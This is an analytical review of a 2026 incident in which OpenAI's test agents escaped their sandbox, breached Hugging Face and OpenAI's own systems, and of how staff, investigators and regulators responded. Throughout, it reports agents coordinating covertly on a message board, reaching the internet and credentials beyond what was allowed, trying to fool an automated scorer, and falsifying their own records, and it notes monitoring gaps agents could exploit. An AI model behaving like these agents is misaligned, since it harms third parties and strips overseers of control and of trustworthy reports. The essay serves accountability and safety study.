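In July 2026, during internal tests, AI agents at OpenAI left their test environment, broke into the systems of the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and took some private data and code. Officials in California and Brussels had to decide whether their reporting rules applied. OpenAI and a team of outsiders each published a long account, so this is probably the best documented control incident so far. Readers can therefore judge how well people did at nearly every step, from the first warnings to the repairs.

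The test measured how well models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products because it wanted to know the full extent of the models' abilities. Measuring this is sensible, but removing the safeguards left the test environment's isolation and the people monitoring it as the main protection.

### Six weeks of warnings

The first warning came in late May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents that were meant to work separately left each other notes. The team also saw agents reach the internet without permission. That would already count as a control incident under the definition that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October.

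Whoever ran the work could presumably have paused it. OpenAI has not said whom the team told, or whether anyone with authority over the company's other tests heard about it. Nobody could fairly expect the team to predict what happened in July from what it saw, because models often find unintended shortcuts and the first note on the board, from 12 May, only asked for a missing file. Failing to pass the observation on is harder to excuse, because reporting it took no foresight and a short message to the security staff would have made the next two warnings look very different.

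On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity inside the research network. Responders traced it to agents in the hacking test and found that the agents were using the message board and a shared service to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The responders had some reason to be relaxed. A hacking test produces alerts that look like hacking, and an engineer who has closed dozens of them may take one more as normal. OpenAI's report doesn't include the number of such alerts staff usually handled. But the responders had more than an ambiguous alert, because they had established that agents which should have been isolated were communicating. Given the costs in the earlier example of a stop decision, the staff should have let the test run only if they were more than 99.5% sure that stopping it would prevent nothing serious. Stopping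 one test probably costs much less than the stop in that example, which would make the case for stopping even stronger.

The advice therefore looks poor, judged by what the staff knew that day. But the staff may not be wholly to blame. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the on-call staff had little guidance.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the shared service. Responders investigated on 5 July and found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They did several things well. They took the service offline, preserved its storage for later study, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The next day they also told the supplier about a flaw in its software.

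They had also been lucky to find the takeover, which they noticed only after the agents had overloaded the service. Quieter agents might have kept control for weeks. The takeover therefore deserved a thorough investigation, but the investigation lasted only about two days. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's own log, agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and had a new message board that afternoon.

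OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although on-call staff had linked it to the same test eight days earlier. So the leaders treated the event as a damaged service and repaired it, which left at least two causes in place.

One problem was the test itself. OpenAI later found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any of its models, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Agents that were trained to persist and had no accepted way to give up looked for another way to pass.

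The other cause was the model that did most of the damage. It had been in training during the weeks when the message board and the forbidden internet access were available, and OpenAI found that this kind of behaviour had sometimes earned rewards. Rebuilding the service gave the engineers clean software but did not change what the model had learned, so a rollback has to cover the model as well as the systems around it.

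Some criticism of the restart relies on hindsight. The agents got out the second time through a weakness that even the supplier did not know about, so nobody could have been expected to block it. But agents that had just taken over one service were more likely than most to find a second way out, and anyone who knew about the message board, the internet access and the takeover would have had good reason to wait. Nobody involved in the restart seems to have known about all three. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart.

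### The breach and the week after it

The agents got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. Apparently nobody at OpenAI knew about the attack during those three days, so only Hugging Face could have stopped it. It did so with its own security staff and AI tools, a good example of a defence outside the model that works whoever the attacker is.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, saying that an autonomous AI agent was behind it. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

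That question seems almost absurd, but mostly in hindsight, since many people could have been running such an agent. OpenAI had more reason for suspicion than most companies because it had found its own agents in control of a service less than two weeks before. A single incident log covering May, June and early July might have prompted somebody to check.

OpenAI found out through a different alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when its monitoring picked up unusual activity in the company's research systems, which agents were by then attacking. At 14:43 the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. If the responders had stopped all the tests within an hour and then investigated, they would have protected those secrets.

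On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Nine days after the break-in, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

Shutting down the model took nine more days. OpenAI blocked the hacking test on 20 July and by 23 July reported that all work with the model's family had stopped. It halted training and use of the main model and models derived from it on 25 July, then on 29 July found one more version still running at low volume. Apparently the company had no complete list of where these models were in use, which a duty officer would need to shut them all down.

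OpenAI did much better at disclosing the incident. It informed Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and the public on 21 July, without waiting for a full explanation. The Australian government waited much longer to hear about the breach of its Medicare portal.

A fast first notice will contain mistakes. OpenAI (2026) called the main model "pre-release" in its notice, then explained a week later that it was a research prototype never meant for the public. OpenAI also wrote that the agents were after the test's solutions, but the outside investigators later concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Many already had the right answers but believed the scorer would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for that, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

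Pressure for more detail grew quickly. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that AI executives were demanding a fuller account, and that OpenAI had promised a technical report overseen by its board's safety committee. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after the first notice, a shorter wait than for the preliminary facts on the Tempe crash.

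### The outside inquiry

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report by the three outsiders OpenAI had invited in. They were on site for six days, which was far too little time to read all the agents' transcripts themselves.

OpenAI set the scope and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded both the observation in late May and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The terms also excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs, how well the safeguards had worked, and how far the security breach went. The decision of 27 June was therefore outside the permitted subjects, although it fell within the dates. Wijk and colleagues also did not answer some of the questions in METR's proposals, including how training had produced the behaviour.

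The investigators had no access to the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents involved. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read the transcripts. It often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. It once left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

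Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting investigators at all, but object that the company that built the model and let it escape also chose the investigators, decided what they saw, and will decide how to respond to the findings. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, published by the European think tank cep, makes a similar comparison with aviation, where independent investigators cover test flights as well as commercial ones.

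Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the researchers had done a good job but had said little about OpenAI's organisational failures. His criticism seems the most serious, because the worst mistakes in the timeline were decisions by people, and the public has only OpenAI's account of those decisions.

Still, the inquiry was worth having. No law required OpenAI to show those transcripts to outside researchers, and without the inquiry, the company's account would probably have been the only one available that summer. The researchers corrected the early explanation of the agents' motive. They also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious experiments. They found that agents had rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to the automated scorer.

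They could even check some of what OpenAI gave them. They took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. OpenAI had evidently not handed over a small, flattering selection.

However, that fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the third visit. Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote that it greatly changed their understanding of what the agents as a group had been trying to do. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. If it had kept to that plan, the outsiders might have published a much less accurate report in good faith, and readers would have had no way to tell.

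The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. It is an excellent precedent for sharing raw data early, but other companies could also cite it to justify setting the scope of inquiries into themselves. Cotra, another of the three, said that the public should not have to rely on companies volunteering, which is also the critics' view.

### What the reporting rules caught

California's law did not require a report. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said the event "did not meet the threshold". Nobody had died or been injured, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

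The state might have had reason to reconsider whether the law's clause on models that deceive their developers applied. Snow spoke 16 days before the two reports appeared, and one of them described agents falsifying records during a test designed to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the clause covers this, but would struggle to show that the falsification had materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. It is unclear whether the state reconsidered once it had the reports.

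The emergency office defended the result by saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That defense is fair for an incident like a stolen laptop, but an escape by a developer's own agents is close to the danger the law's supporters had in mind. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the event. OpenAI opposed that bill and has since called for the current law to be strengthened.

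OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the incident was reportable under the AI Act but that later ones may not be. One difficulty is that OpenAI never released the main model, and the duty to report begins only when a model goes on the market. *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, from The Next Web, explains this rule. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, so that model's involvement may be a firmer basis for a report. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Hugging Face could have suffered nearly the same harm without the AI Office having a clear right to be told.

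OpenAI reported other incidents less consistently, and its fastest disclosure was about the one attack whose victim had already gone public. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the separate RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI did file a report on a German wiki that its agents had taken over for two months in the spring, but the Commission would not say when it was filed. Outside researchers had discovered that takeover, and when OpenAI publicly confirmed it on 5 September, its leaders had known about it for weeks.

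In October, the EU's AI Office formally requested information from OpenAI, and from Anthropic about its own escaped agents, after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). By early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Publicly, it said only that it was still assessing their replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers an escape during testing, but people familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the Commission could still treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

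*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August and that other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general also announced an investigation. Members of Congress demanded records, with little success. These investigators can ask questions that the invited outsiders could not, such as why the test continued after 27 June. But the answers may come late and through lawyers, because the investigators are looking for a violation.

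### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the event a "warning shot" and admitted that weaknesses in the company's handling of early warnings contributed to it. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) gives that admission more weight than the software flaws. The timeline supports this reading, since the company had three chances to stop before the agents reached Hugging Face.

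Some of the changes slowed OpenAI's model development. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, and the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra. It also quarantined the main model, which preserves it as evidence, though nobody outside OpenAI can use that evidence yet.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Before the incident, software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not the tests from which the agents in this incident escaped. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

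That may well be true, but it is weak evidence about the next incident. OpenAI knew what to look for and had used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at spotting this behaviour. A fairer test would plant new kinds of misconduct without telling the monitoring team. METR reported in October that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, as of 21 July, had gaps that an agent could have used to avoid detection.

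An earlier alert might not have helped either, because people received the alert of 27 June and let the test continue. A new rule for responders may matter more than the software. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The alarm on 27 June was real, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert as one of the most severe. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have done so, because the rule is tied to the reasoning monitors and that alert came from a network tool.

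The company is also centralising its incident response, with written triggers for escalation, a list of which teams must take part, and specified powers to stop a run or approve a restart. This addresses the failure to connect the events of May, June and July. The company also plans to reward models for stopping safely when a task is broken, which addresses a cause that the July repair did not.

The published plan, however, is incomplete by the standard for a corrective action. It lists no individual owners or completion dates. Some items listed under "changes made" were still in development in August, including the tool that would let responders halt a whole category of tests at once. OpenAI's own safety bodies reviewed the plan, but the outside investigators had agreed not to assess it.

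### Verdicts by task

Most of the verdicts on people's decisions rest on OpenAI's own account, which no outsider has fully checked.

| Task | Evidence | Verdict | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice near misses | Staff saw trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Noticed each time, but nobody connected them | Who heard about the May observation |
| Stop in time | The test continued after 27 June; on 19 July the first stops came five and a half hours after the alert | Poor, even without hindsight | Whether on-call staff felt free to stop a test |
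| Restart safely | Tests resumed two days after responders found the takeover; agents were online again within a day | Poor, though those in charge lacked facts that colleagues had | Who approved the restart |
| Tell the victim and the public | Hugging Face heard the same day, the public the next | Good | How long OpenAI would have taken if Hugging Face had stayed silent |
| Report to governments | Below California's threshold; OpenAI notified the EU | Adequate by the company, weak by the rules | Whether EU law covers tests of unreleased models |
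| Investigate independently | Three outsiders, six days, scope set by OpenAI | Useful on the agents, nearly silent on the company | Why staff decided as they did; how training produced the behaviour |
| Fix the causes | Paused training, wider monitoring, a pause rule, central response | Promising but unproven | Which changes are finished, and whether they work |
| Keep the knowledge | Two long public reports and a preserved model, but OpenAI dismissed two staff who had worked on its investigation | Mixed | Whether outsiders will ever be able to test the model |
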